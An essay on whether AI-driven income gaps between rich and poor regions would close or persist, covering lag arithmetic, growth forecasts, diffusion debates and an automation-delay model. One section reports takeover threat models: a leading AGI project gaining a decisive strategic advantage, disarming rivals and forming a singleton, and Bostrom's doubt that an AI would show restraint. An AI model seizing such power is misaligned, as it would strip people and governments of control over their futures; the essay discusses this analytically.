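# Would AI-driven divergence between world regions be transient or persistent?

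## What makes a gap between regions transient or persistent

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If it arrives, it will most likely arrive first in the United States or China, whose companies build the most capable models. Other regions might then catch up within a few years, stay behind for generations, or never catch up. Economists and AI researchers disagree about which to expect.

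If AI transforms the American economy in 2030 and the Malian economy later, how long will the delay be? And will the gap that opens during the delay ever close once AI has transformed both economies?

The spread of industrial technology is a rough precedent for AI-driven divergence. In 1800, income per person in Britain was about five times that in Mali, and today it is about 25 times, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay by Rafael Latham-Proença, who makes grants there to speed up growth in poor countries. The benefits of industrial technology did eventually reach Mali, but so slowly that the ratio is still far higher than it was in 1800.

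A frontier economy uses the most productive technology available. At present, the main one is the United States, joined by China in AI. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from where it was first used to other places, and the adoption lag is how many years a region trails the frontier in using it. Catch-up growth is the faster growth a poorer economy can achieve by adopting methods and capital already in use elsewhere. If it lasts long enough, it produces convergence, a lasting fall in the ratio of rich regions' income per person to that of poor ones. Divergence is a rise in that ratio. The boldest predictions concern superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Transformative AI doesn't require AI that capable, since systems no smarter than a competent employee could still transform an economy if there were enough of them.

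### Years behind and times poorer

A region can be behind in time, for example by 30 years, or in level, for example by being three times poorer. *A New Measure of Disparities in Development* (Sicherl 1987) proposed reporting both gaps. It defines time distance as the number of years between one group reaching a given level and the other group reaching it. In one of its examples, men's average wage in 1976 was 37% above women's, and women in 1976 earned what men had earned in 1969, a time distance of seven years. The 37% gap corresponded to seven years because wages were growing at roughly 4.5% a year. At 2% growth, the same gap would have put women about 16 years behind.

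The link between the two gaps is simple when growth is steady. Let the leader's income grow at a rate g, and let the follower move along exactly the same path D years later. The follower's income today is what the leader's was D years ago, and since then the leader's income has grown by a factor of e raised to the power g × D, where e is about 2.718. So:

income ratio = exp(g × D)

At 2% annual growth, a leading region's output is 2.7 times that of a region 50 years behind. At 20% growth, the same lag produces a ratio of about 22,000, while a five-year lag produces a ratio of 2.7.

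| Growth per year | 5 years behind | 10 years behind | 50 years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 5% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 12 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 2.7 | 148 |
| 20% | 2.7 | 7.4 | 22,000 |

(These rates compound continuously. If the 20% comes once a year, like interest on a savings account, the bottom right figure is about 9,100, which is hardly more comforting.)

Sicherl showed that the formula can also be rearranged to give the lag, which is the logarithm of the ratio divided by the growth rate. A ratio of 25, like the one between Britain and Mali, amounts to a lag of about 160 years if both economies grow at 2% a year, but only 16 years if they grow at 20%. Mali could therefore be 16 years behind Britain while its people were still 25 times poorer.

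In the formula, the ratio depends only on growth multiplied by lag. If AI raises growth tenfold, the ratio stays the same if lags fall to a tenth of their former length, and becomes far larger if lags don't change. There is some reason to expect lags to shorten. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), the technical note behind his essay, derives the lag from the falling cost of machines. A firm automates a task once a machine does it more cheaply than a worker. This happens later where wages are low or electricity is unreliable, but a faster fall in machine costs shortens that delay as well as raising growth at the frontier.

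He doesn't think this settles the matter. Huge returns should speed up adoption where weak incentives are holding it back, but they may do little where power, skills or foreign currency are scarce, or where suppliers sell their machines to high-wage markets first.

Whether a gap lasts also depends on whether fast growth ends. At any moment the ratio equals the leader's own growth over the past D years, so when the leader slows down, the follower draws closer without any special effort. Suppose a leader grows at 2%, then at 20% for 15 years, then at 2% again, with a follower always five years behind. The ratio starts at 1.1, climbs to 2.7, and returns to 1.1 five years after the leader slows. If the leader never slows, the ratio stays at 2.7. Under superexponential growth, where the growth rate itself keeps rising, the ratio keeps rising even if the lag stays at five years. Latham-Proença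 uses the term "detachment window" for the period in which AI is speeding up the frontier and the followers have yet to receive the full boost.

This assumes that the follower is on the same path. A region that ends up with permanently less automation than the frontier can't usefully be described as late, and no value of D describes it. Latham-Proença acknowledges in his note that the eventual boost would be smaller as well as later if a region had a lasting shortfall in intensity of use, meaning how much of its production relies on the technology once it has arrived.

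### Three tests of persistence

A gap between regions can be called transient even if it lasts more than a century. Robert Lucas, a Nobel laureate in economics, used the Industrial Revolution to argue that great inequality between countries is a temporary phase. In his account (Lucas 2004, *The Industrial Revolution*), incomes per person were roughly equal across the world until about 1800, at $600 to $700 a year in 1985 dollars. By 1850 the English-speaking countries were about twice as rich as Africa and most of Asia, and by 1900 perhaps six times as rich. Average income in the poorer group stayed near $600 until 1950, so a century and a half of industrial growth elsewhere had not raised living standards there. After that, Japan, whose income in 1900 had been barely different from the rest of Asia's, rose to a level comparable with the United States. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong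 Kong went from among the very poorest to a third of American income or more.

(The starting point is disputable. Lucas doubts that differences in 1800 were larger than a factor of two anywhere, while Latham-Proença's figure for Britain and Mali is five. If Lucas is right, the later divergence was worse than the Malian comparison suggests.)

Whether that history counts as transient depends on what one asks of it, and there are three things worth asking about AI too.

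A divergence between regions is transient if the ratio of their incomes returns to its level before AI arrived, which is already far from equality. If Britain is 25 times as rich as Mali in 2030, 100 times as rich in 2050 and 25 times as rich again in 2070, then AI has caused a transient divergence, even though Mali is still poor. By this test, the divergence caused by the Industrial Revolution was transient for Japan but has so far been persistent for Mali.

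Whether a gap is transient depends on how long it lasts relative to a human lifetime. In Sicherl's framework, the number of years needed to close a gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the leader and the follower, divided by the difference between their growth rates. A follower that only matches the leader's growth therefore never closes the gap. To bring the ratio between Britain and Mali from 25 back to five, Mali would have to outgrow Britain by three percentage points a year for about 54 years. Reaching full equality at that pace would take 107 years. With a ratio of 22,000, even a follower that outgrew the leader by ten points every year would need a century. A 15-year gap takes up only part of most people's working lives, but a 100-year gap lasts for the whole life of nearly everyone born into it, and is transient only on a timescale of centuries.

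The remaining test is whether a temporary lead changes who owns things, holds power or controls territory in ways that outlast the income difference. Latham-Proença's note lists among these changes ownership of self-replicating capital (machines that build more machines), military and political power, and the ability to write the rules. Such a change is usually called lock-in when ordinary competition or politics can no longer undo it. Income statistics are a poor guide to lock-in because GDP counts what a region produces, whoever owns the equipment. The gap would still count as persistent under this test if a country returned to its old GDP ratio after 20 years but foreigners collected the profits from its mines, power stations and data centres.

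Whether a gap persists also depends on whether one measures access to AI, income or political power. Latham-Proença has a friend in Benin who uses ChatGPT all the time, partly for advice on trading cryptocurrency. As a consumer of AI, this friend is barely behind anyone in Seattle. But Benin's output rises only when its farms, ports and firms use AI productively, which requires machinery, reliable electricity and managers who can reorganise a business around it. Similarly, a poor country might be able to import goods that AI has made very cheap, such as electric cars or a pill that cures most diseases, but its people would still need money to buy them. A region could also match the frontier in income and have no say over the AI systems on which it depends.

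Sicherl observed that in development statistics, two regions can look far apart on one indicator and close on another, depending on how fast each indicator is growing. So the claim that AI will reach everyone quickly and the claim that poor regions will stay behind may both be right, if the first is about phones and the second is about factories.

### How much growth to expect

The arithmetic above is alarming at 20% growth but not at 2%, and forecasters disagree about which rate is the better guide. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Nine of them fall between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points, but the full range is 0.07 to 30 points.

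The lowest estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. He estimates that about 20% of tasks in the American economy are exposed to AI and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. On each of these tasks, AI saves 27% of labour costs, and labour accounts for 57% of the total cost. Multiplying these figures gives a total productivity gain of 0.71% over the decade.

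The method is sound enough as accounting, but the answer depends heavily on inputs from 2023 and 2024 research. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses the same framework with other inputs and gets about 20% over ten years, nearly 30 times as much. That calculation relies on experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, in which each year of progress in frontier models cut the time needed for a task by 8%. It also assumes that automating exposed tasks will be profitable, and still assumes that AI doesn't affect technological progress.

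Very high forecasts come from dropping that last restriction, or from assuming that machines take over nearly all work. As long as people must do some necessary tasks, adding machines brings diminishing returns. Once machines can do everything, including building more machines, returns no longer diminish in this way. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the theoretical literature, conclude that full automation of production would raise the growth rate dramatically even if AI did no research. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh put growth under full automation at about 18% a year in a numerical model. A model from the research group Epoch AI reaches 30%, although its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he doesn't personally expect such rates within ten years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that 30% or more is possible by the end of this decade; *The economic alignment problem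 of artificial intelligence* (2026) treats his view as the "intelligence explosion" scenario, alongside Acemoglu's. If AI also automates research, growth in the models may have no ceiling. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple simulation in which full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors are enough to send growth towards infinity within six years. This isn't a forecast of actual output, but it shows how little automation outside software the mechanism requires in theory.

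Most economists do not expect growth anywhere near 18% a year, even if AI advances rapidly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, and 38 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. The median economist expects American growth of 2.5% a year both around 2030 and around 2050, only a little above official projections. The survey also asked respondents to imagine that AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, a scenario to which economists gave a 14% chance. In that scenario, the median economist forecast annual growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s, and the median AI expert forecast 5.3%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary for general readers, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, growth of 3.5%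 instead of 2.5% would make the American economy a quarter larger in 2050.

The respondents cited slow adoption, ageing populations, infrastructure bottlenecks and the record of earlier technologies. Karger and colleagues also found that the experts disagreed about the long run mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they had different views of how soon it would exist. AI has advanced quickly since the survey was conducted, between October 2025 and February 2026, but better models alone won't settle a dispute about how such models affect growth.

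How far a lagging region falls behind depends on how much AI raises growth at the frontier. Suppose a region receives no benefit from AI for ten years while the frontier receives all of it. On Acemoglu's numbers, the region ends the decade less than 1% further behind. If AI lifts frontier growth from 2.5% to 5.3%, the ratio between the two widens by about a third. If it lifts growth from 2% to 20%, the ratio widens sixfold. A delay of a few years threatens to divide the world for generations only towards this upper end of the range.

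## The case that superintelligence would reach every region quickly

There are two reasons to expect superintelligence to reach every region quickly. Whoever builds it first might end up running the whole world, including Mali. If nobody does, superintelligence could still spread to Mali as mobile phones did, because foreign companies want to sell it there. These reasons are in tension, since the first is strongest if one project is far ahead of all the others, and the second if many rivals sell similar products.

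### One project in charge of the world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the argument from control in *Superintelligence* (2014). He starts with takeoff, the transition from AI about as capable as a person to AI far more capable than any person. Takeoff could be short, because an AI that is good at AI research can help build a better one, which is even better at AI research. This feedback loop is called an intelligence explosion.

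The next premise concerns the length of takeoff relative to the lag between the leading project and its nearest rival. Suppose the lag is six months. If takeoff lasts two months, the leader has had superintelligence for four months when the rival's takeoff begins. If takeoff lasts ten years, the two takeoffs overlap for nine and a half years, and the projects have broadly similar machines throughout. Bostrom thought a lead of months might be enough for the leader to stop everyone else.

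A leader in that position has what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. If the leader uses it to suppress rivals, the result is a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

*The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on when one AI system would come to dominate the rest, treats the comparison between speed and lag as a natural but underspecified first thought. Among other things, the comparison leaves out how powerful the leader must become before others can no longer stop it.

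Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle advanced AI, gives a more concrete version in its note *AGI and World Government* (2026). The note is about the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. If the AI does what its makers want, the project's governing board decides what it does. If AGI then quickly leads to superintelligence, the project might automate more than 99% of the economy, rapidly raise an army, disarm every other military without bloodshed and claim the resources of space. Forethought admits that this is speculative. Its likelihood depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts and how far one project can carry it out alone, all of which are unknown.

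Others might also intervene while they could still stop the leading developer. A private company is the least likely to escape intervention, because its own government has much more force and can take it over. A government-run project has no higher authority above it, but other countries could still threaten war or withhold essential parts for making chips unless they received a copy of the model.

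A leader might also have the advantage without using it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use its bombs to take over the world. Bostrom doubts that an AI would be so restrained, since it might lack the scruples, aversion to risk and internal quarrels that hold human governments back.

Even if a singleton forms, people in Mali wouldn't necessarily live like people in Michigan. Bostrom's definition is about who makes the decisions, and it covers a world democracy as well as a dictatorship. Whoever is in charge may treat regions very differently. In 1943, the government in London had final authority over both Kent and Bengal, but food was rationed in Kent while a famine in Bengal killed some two to three million people.

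A singleton that wanted to equalize incomes between regions could at least afford to. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, puts income per person at about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. Raising 1.2 billion people from the first figure to the second would cost nearly $90 trillion a year, which is most of what the world now produces. After 20 years of 20% annual growth, it would cost about 2% of world output. The singleton could also send engineers, vaccines and power stations wherever it liked without approval from local governments.

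Whoever controls a superintelligence might not choose to spread its benefits to every region. Forethought recommends that countries outside the first AGI project get large benefits from it, along with credible reassurances that the project won't violate their sovereignty later. This recommendation would be unnecessary if the benefits reached outsiders automatically. Forethought makes it partly because frightened outsiders might otherwise steal the model or attack the project. That reason no longer applies once the project has won, because outsiders can no longer threaten it. Poor countries, which have little to threaten anyone with even before then, would depend on promises that others had negotiated or on the goodwill of whoever rules.

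So control could bring superintelligence to every region very fast, but it could equally well leave some regions poor because the ruler prefers it or doesn't care.

### Copies, experts and competing suppliers

The argument from trade needs no goodwill. Once a company has trained a model, another copy costs almost nothing, although running it takes chips and electricity. Those chips can be in another country, so a user in Benin needs only a phone and a connection. Latham-Proença even considers whether poor countries might adopt AI faster than rich ones, since Africa's population is young and has overtaken America's in adopting some digital services. (His question is whether automation would follow at the same rate.)

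AI could also supply the expertise that earlier technologies required and poor countries lacked. A tractor is of little use where nobody can repair it, as is a hospital scanner where nobody can read the scans. The "powerful AI" Amodei describes would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and its owners could run millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. A government with three qualified power engineers could add thousands of AI ones within hours. If a region is behind because it lacks skills, AI would offer a remedy that no country had during the Industrial Revolution.

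Competition then determines the price. A single supplier could charge nearly as much as its AI was worth to the customer. Several suppliers with similar models would undercut each other until the price was close to the cost of running the model, and most of the benefit would go to the customer. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, would further limit what suppliers could charge, provided these models weren't too far behind the suppliers' own.

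In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought considers a scenario where only American companies have superintelligent AI. They would have an enormous amount of intellectual labour to sell. That labour would be worth most when combined with things AI companies don't have, such as factories, raw materials and manual workers. Most of these are outside the United States, which accounts for about a quarter of world output.

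American AI therefore directs German workers in German factories, telling them how to use their existing machines to build new and better ones, including robots. If only one American company has such an AI, it may take most of the profit. If several do, competition between them may let the German firms keep most of it. In both cases the robots are in Germany, and any robots they build will also be there at first. The American government could forbid its companies to sell this AI to Germany, but they would lose a lot of revenue and might lose the German market to Chinese suppliers.

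Davidson concludes that most manufacturing after AGI would take place outside the United States, even if America had a big lead in AI. He calls the whole post speculative and says he is most uncertain about how fast technology would spread.

The example works well for Germany because Germany already has many factories. Suppose that robots double in number every year wherever there are some to begin with. After ten years, every country that had any robots has about a thousand times as many, but its share of the world's robots is unchanged, so Mali's share is still close to zero. Owners might ship robots to Mali if land, minerals or sunlight became scarce elsewhere, and Malian workers' labour would be valuable for as long as robots were in short supply. But in the example, the places with the most robots gain the most new ones, so it is much better evidence that Germany would keep up with America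 than that Mali would catch up with Germany.

Davidson wonders whether American companies could take most of the profit even if production was abroad, and then use it to buy up most of the world's physical capital. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, pressed this point in the comments on the post. He observed that European colonisers built many impressive railways, mines and plantations in Africa and India, often through peaceful trade. Davidson agreed that the comparison was chilling, but replied that whatever American companies make in Germany is part of German output, which the German government can tax. A state with a capable tax office and some bargaining power might benefit from foreign-owned factories, but many poor countries have neither.

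### Amodei's hopes and doubts

Amodei applies ideas like these to poor countries, and he is most optimistic about health. He thinks perhaps half of AI's medical benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. Some inventions are inherently easy to distribute. Malaria drugs must reach patients each time they are infected, but a vaccine might need only one dose, and releasing genetically altered mosquitoes might not require reaching patients at all. Such a campaign requires a few central decisions rather than a working clinic in every village.

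He hopes that two sources of growth will raise incomes in poor countries. The first is AI advice to finance ministries and central banks. He thinks it might work as well as, or better than, the good decisions by planners that led several East Asian economies to grow at about 10% a year in the late 20th century. The second is the natural spread of new technology through markets, which is how mobile phones reached sub-Saharan Africa. If each contributed 10 percentage points, poor countries would grow at 20% a year, and he estimates that sub-Saharan Africa would reach China's present income per person in five to ten years.

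An economy growing by 20% a year would take about ten years to raise income per person from $2,000 to near China's level of around $13,000. Income per person would be about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. If the population also grew by 2.5% a year, the ten-year figure would be only $9,700.

This would make the people concerned five or six times as rich as before, but whether it would count as convergence depends on how fast America grows. American income per person is now nearly 38 times the African figure. If African income per person grew at 20% a year for ten years and American income at 2%, the ratio would fall to about seven. If American income grew at 10%, the ratio would fall to 16, and if it grew at 20%, the ratio wouldn't fall at all. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei repeats that sustained growth of 10% to 20% a year may be possible,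 so a poor country might achieve his best case and still be just as far behind in relative terms.

In 2024 he called the best case "a dream scenario, not what happens by default", and he was less confident that AI could reduce inequality between countries than that it could invent things. He thought invention depends mostly on intelligence, while economies also depend on what people will allow. Corruption and poverty reinforce each other, governments may not want an AI finance minister, and patients may refuse treatments that work. He also worried about countries that hadn't industrialised before automation arrived. Even with strong efforts, he didn't expect the poorest countries to catch up within the first few years.

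Critics thought even this was too hopeful. Schram (2024), in *The AI Development Fallacy*, replied that smartphones and the internet had already reached the remotest parts of the global south, and that the record of "technological leapfrogging" there was very different from the one Amodei's essay implied. Mobile phones reached sub-Saharan Africa quickly, but income per person there is still $2,000, so they are a better precedent for fast access than for catching up.

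In 2026, Amodei wrote more about how the benefits might fail to spread. *The Adolescence of Technology* raises the possibility of "geographic inequality", in which Silicon Valley becomes a separate economy running at a different speed and leaves the rest of the world behind. He accepts that some firms will take years to adopt AI, but thinks that start-ups will either help or replace them. This would speed up adoption without necessarily spreading the income, because the start-ups and their owners might all be in California. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that powerful AI would make growth very easy to achieve, but not the distribution of benefits, wealth and political freedom.

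In *What Happens to Developing Countries in an AI-Driven World*, a clip from his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei suggests some remedies, including building data centres in Africa and starting AI-driven biotech companies in poor countries, with philanthropists paying for part of the effort. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, proposes a coalition of democracies that would share AI's benefits among its members and help bring them to developing countries, for instance by agreeing on common rules for approving drugs. He hopes that the whole world would eventually join. Until then, how quickly a poor country received the benefits might depend on whether it was a member.

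Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still lists much faster economic growth among the benefits of AI, but calls on companies to slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. If this worked, it would also help regions that are behind, because the same delay would leave them less far behind a slower-moving frontier.

### Whether copying speeds up with everything else

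The argument from trade depends on technology crossing borders about as quickly as the leader improves it. Davidson thinks it often would, because copying is easier than inventing. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting methods that already existed. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, it published a graph showing how performance rose with computing power. Davidson thinks this announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce.

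Kokotajlo disagreed. His argument goes back to Kokotajlo (2019), which answers the common view that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution, with many projects sharing their progress through trade and theft. In a comment on Davidson's post, he wrote that leaks, spying and imitation happen at human pace. Even if China were advancing at 100 times the normal speed, foreign engineers would still need about as long as they do now to take a new Chinese product apart, understand it and build their own. Leaks and spying also depend on people who know secrets, and an AI company might have no human staff who knew anything important.

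Davidson replied that if an economy grows 100 times as fast, it must also move goods and adopt products 100 times as fast, which helps products spread abroad. He also asked why AI would speed up invention more than imitation. An imitator starts with clues, such as a finished product or a public demonstration, so it should need less time than the inventor did.

How far behind a lagging region falls depends on whether copying speeds up as much as progress does. Suppose that copying a product takes a year, so the follower is a year behind the leader. If the leader starts making 100 years of ordinary progress every year and copying still takes a year, the follower will be 100 ordinary years behind. If copying also speeds up a hundredfold, it will take less than four days, and the follower will still be only one ordinary year behind.

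It turned out that Davidson was imagining followers that had their own superintelligent AI or could rent it, while Kokotajlo was imagining unaided humans. Kokotajlo agreed that imitation might speed up almost as much as invention if Germany, France and Brazil each had a superintelligent workforce, but he doubted that they would have one in time. He thought a Chinese AI six months behind the American one would be hopelessly uncompetitive during an intelligence explosion, and a product that took even a month or two to copy might be obsolete by then.

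Davidson granted much of this. He estimated that a six-month lead in a very fast explosion might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. But he expected progress in AI software to level off eventually, at which point Germany would have AI about as good as America's. If building robots and factories took many more years, Germany could use those years to catch up. Kokotajlo thought the leader would be building factories well before the software levelled off, and might by then be too far ahead for others to catch up. He put the chance that superintelligent AI could go from designs to working nanotechnology within three months at between 5% and 50%, and Davidson agreed it was above 5%.

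Whether the Germans could rent the best AI would also depend on how its owner made money. A company that lived by selling access to its model would gladly sell to German firms, even if they used it to copy American products. A company that designed those products itself would have good reason to forbid this. With several American suppliers, German firms would probably find one that was willing. With only one, they might not. (A government might also restrict such sales deliberately in order to pull ahead.)

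I find it hard to see how either man could be right about every technology at once.

 

How much a lag shrinks is limited by the part that AI speeds up least. Suppose that copying a product takes six months to work out how it is made and six months to build and equip a factory. If AI makes the first step 100 times as fast but doesn't speed up the second, the lag falls from 12 months to just over six. If the frontier is also moving at 100 times its normal speed, six months is equivalent to 50 years of ordinary progress.

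Almost nothing slows the spread of digital services. A better tutor, translator or medical adviser can reach every connected phone within hours of its release. Design should speed up nearly as much, at least where customers can use a good model. An AI could draw up plans for a power station suited to the Malian climate, or use photographs and a few measurements to work out how a foreign pump is made.

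Producing and moving physical goods is harder to speed up. Davidson's claim about transport can't be true of a single shipment, since a container ship travels at about 20 knots, and 100 times that is well above Concorde's top speed. The number of ships could grow a hundredfold, but someone would first have to build them and the ports to receive them. Concrete takes weeks to reach full strength, however well the building is designed. Amodei makes a similar point about laboratories, where cells and animals grow at their own speed and many experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones.

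Getting permits can take even longer. A new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation, according to Amodei, who fears that a flood of AI-designed drugs would overwhelm regulators. Regulators could shorten the wait by accepting computer simulations in place of some tests, but legislators and officials would have to agree first. Trust also takes time. A ministry may hesitate to let a foreign company's AI run its power grid, and a farmer may want to see a neighbour's harvest before trying a new seed. Amodei expects AI to find ways around many such obstacles eventually, but he leaves open how long this would take.

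A model from RAND, an American research organisation, allows for such differences in speed. It covers two economies competing over AGI, and tracks the gap in the quality of their technology separately from the gaps in how intensively they use it and how much hardware they have.

Slow construction and permitting also hold back the leading region. If they were equally slow everywhere, growth at the frontier would stay modest, and so would the gap between regions. In *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler, Clark, who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, predicts growth of only 3% to 5% a year, largely because digital advances are slow to change the physical world. At those rates, a delay of a few years would do a region little harm.

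Delays that are longer in poor countries than in rich ones are more dangerous. Suppose that connecting a factory to the electricity grid takes two years in Texas and six in Mali, and that AI halves both waits. Mali's extra delay falls from four years to two. But if annual growth at the frontier rises from 2% to 20% at the same time, the extra delay widens the income ratio by 44%, up from 8%.

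## How a delay in adoption becomes an income gap, and four ways it could end

Even if machines became cheaper at the same speed everywhere, poor countries would automate later than rich ones. Latham-Proença built a simple model to estimate how long the delay would be and how much income it would cost. Under the model's central settings, countries that automate ten years late end up with about a fifth of the income they would have had without the delay.

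### Why a poor country automates later

In the model, an economy is a long list of tasks, such as driving a truck, welding a joint or filing taxes, each of which a person or a machine can do. Every task is necessary, so no amount of welding can make up for a lack of driving. As AI makes machines cheaper than workers at one task after another, firms automate the easiest tasks first. The share of tasks that machines do rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again when only the hardest tasks are left.

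A poor country goes through the same sequence but takes each step later. In the Coefficient Giving essay, a robot that replaces one worker costs $50,000 a year to own and run. The worker costs $65,000 a year in Seattle and $2,000 in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi. An employer would save $15,000 a year by using the robot in Seattle but lose $48,000 in Lilongwe. If the robot's cost halves every three years, it will reach $2,000 in about 14 years. At that rate, it fell below $65,000 about a year ago, so employers in Lilongwe would automate this task about 15 years after those in Seattle.

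The general formula for the lag is:

D = h × log2(R)

Here h is the number of years machine costs take to halve. R is the poor country's cost disadvantage, which is the ratio of machine cost to worker cost there divided by the same ratio at the frontier. In the Lilongwe example, R is 32.5, so machine costs must halve about five times to overcome it. In Latham-Proença's central case, R is 10 and h is three years, which gives a lag of about ten years.

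His disadvantage is smaller than the wage gap because it depends on the cost per account, not on wages alone. A Malawian accountant may earn a thirtieth of what a Seattle accountant earns, but also processes fewer accounts a year. If the accountant in Lilongwe processes a quarter as many, R falls to about eight and the lag to nine years. Each doubling of the disadvantage adds three years, so the lag rises to 12 years if power cuts and higher interest rates also make the robot twice as expensive to run in Lilongwe.

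Low wages and scarce capital are two of the four reasons he gives for expecting a delay. Crop-spraying drones, humanoid robots and self-driving trucks are expensive, and firms in poor countries pay more to borrow. He expects borrowing to become even more expensive, because fast growth at the frontier would draw investors' money there. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* reaches a compatible result with a model of two countries that differ only in overall productivity. In that model, better robots benefit the advanced country more, and incomes diverge.

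Poor countries are also short of things that machines depend on, from electricity to capable managers. A Chinese car plant with hundreds of robots can easily add one more, but a country with no car plants would have to build one first. *Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?* (Björkegren, Lagakos and VanVuren, 2026) also cites missing skills, institutions and equipment as concerns. According to Infobae's *Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), the paper adds an obstacle that Latham-Proença leaves out: rich countries might use most of the available AI services and drive up the price for everyone else.

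The remaining reason is that poor countries do more physical work. Much of America's output comes from banking, law, software and other desk work, which AI does best at present, while much of Mali's comes from farms and mines. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), a paper from the OECD, likewise warns that low-income countries may gain less because they have few knowledge-intensive services. Latham-Proença doesn't put this into the formula, where both countries have the same mix of tasks. (He does check his ten years against history. Recent digital technologies reached slow adopters six to eight years after fast ones, and he adds a few years because a country may have a technology and hardly use it.)

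He also makes the questionable assumption that the cost disadvantage stays fixed throughout the transition. If wages in Seattle rose fivefold relative to wages in Lilongwe, R would rise fivefold and the lag would grow by seven years. If automation pushed Seattle's wages down, the lag would shrink. Economists can't say which is more likely. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, the review by Trammell and Korinek, concludes that wages may rise or fall when machines do nearly everything.

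### From a late start to a fivefold gap

To convert automation into growth, Latham-Proença sets frontier growth at 2% a year before AI and 18% once machines can do everything, then joins the two points with a curve. Along the curve, automating another tenth of the tasks people now do multiplies growth (before subtracting machines that wear out) by about 1.13. He admits that the curve is a convenient approximation and doesn't follow from the theory.

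The frontier takes 15 years to automate fully. It grows about 4% in year five, 12% in year ten and 18% in year 15. The other countries get the same boost ten years later.

He then compares two futures for the same group of countries, the low- and middle-income world outside China. In one it automates without delay, and in the other it does so ten years late. Income per person starts at $4,200 in both, and would grow by 2.5% a year without AI. His equations give these paths:

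| Year | Income if it automates at once | Income if it automates 10 years late | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4,200 | $4,200 | 1 |
| 5 | $5,000 | $4,800 | 1.04 |
| 10 | $7,600 | $5,400 | 1.4 |
| 15 | $17,000 | $6,400 | 2.7 |
| 20 | $42,700 | $9,700 | 4.4 |
| 25 | $108,000 | $21,800 | 4.95 |

At any moment, the gap consists of the growth that AI has added on the early path during the previous ten years. For the first few years this is almost nothing. The gap is still widening when the frontier stops accelerating in year 15, because the late countries have then barely begun to automate. From year 25 both paths receive the full boost, and the ratio settles at:

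exp(B × D)

B is the final boost from AI, here 16 percentage points, and D is ten years, so the ratio is exp(1.6), or 4.95. This is the steady-growth formula again, with AI's contribution in place of total growth. Latham-Proença sets the detachment window at 25 years in his technical note but at 15 in his essay. The longer figure is more useful because the ratio nearly doubles after year 15.

The 4.95 compares poor countries' incomes with what they would have been had those countries automated sooner, not with incomes in rich countries, so it isn't the ratio between America and Mali. In the model, poor countries' ordinary growth is half a percentage point faster than the frontier's, so the income ratio between the two groups would rise by a factor of about 4.4 over the 25 years. Countries that began ten times poorer than the frontier would end up 44 times poorer.

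They would still be far richer than they are now. Even on the late path, income per person is $21,800 in year 25, compared with $7,800 if AI had never raised growth. That future is pretty good if you care only about absolute poverty, though not nearly as good as the one in which income reaches $108,000.

### How much depends on the settings

Latham-Proença assumes full automation to explore a strong takeoff, and says he has no useful estimate of how far automation would really go. If machines take over only half of the tasks that people still do, frontier growth reaches 7.7% instead of 18%. The boost is then 5.7 percentage points and the final ratio about 1.8.

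| Share of remaining human tasks automated | Final boost (B) | Ratio, 5 years late | Ratio, 10 years late | Ratio, 20 years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.7 points | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 75% | 10.1 points | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 16 points | 2.2 | 4.95 | 25 |

The 18% is also fragile, because it depends on a high rate of investment. It comes from a numerical example by Korinek and Suh, in which each dollar of machines produces 50 cents of output a year and a tenth of the machines wear out annually. People in the example invest 56% of output, so the stock of machines grows by 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10, or 18% a year. If they invested 25%, it would grow by 2.5%. They invest so much because machines are so profitable, but a democracy with pensioners would find it hard to do the same.

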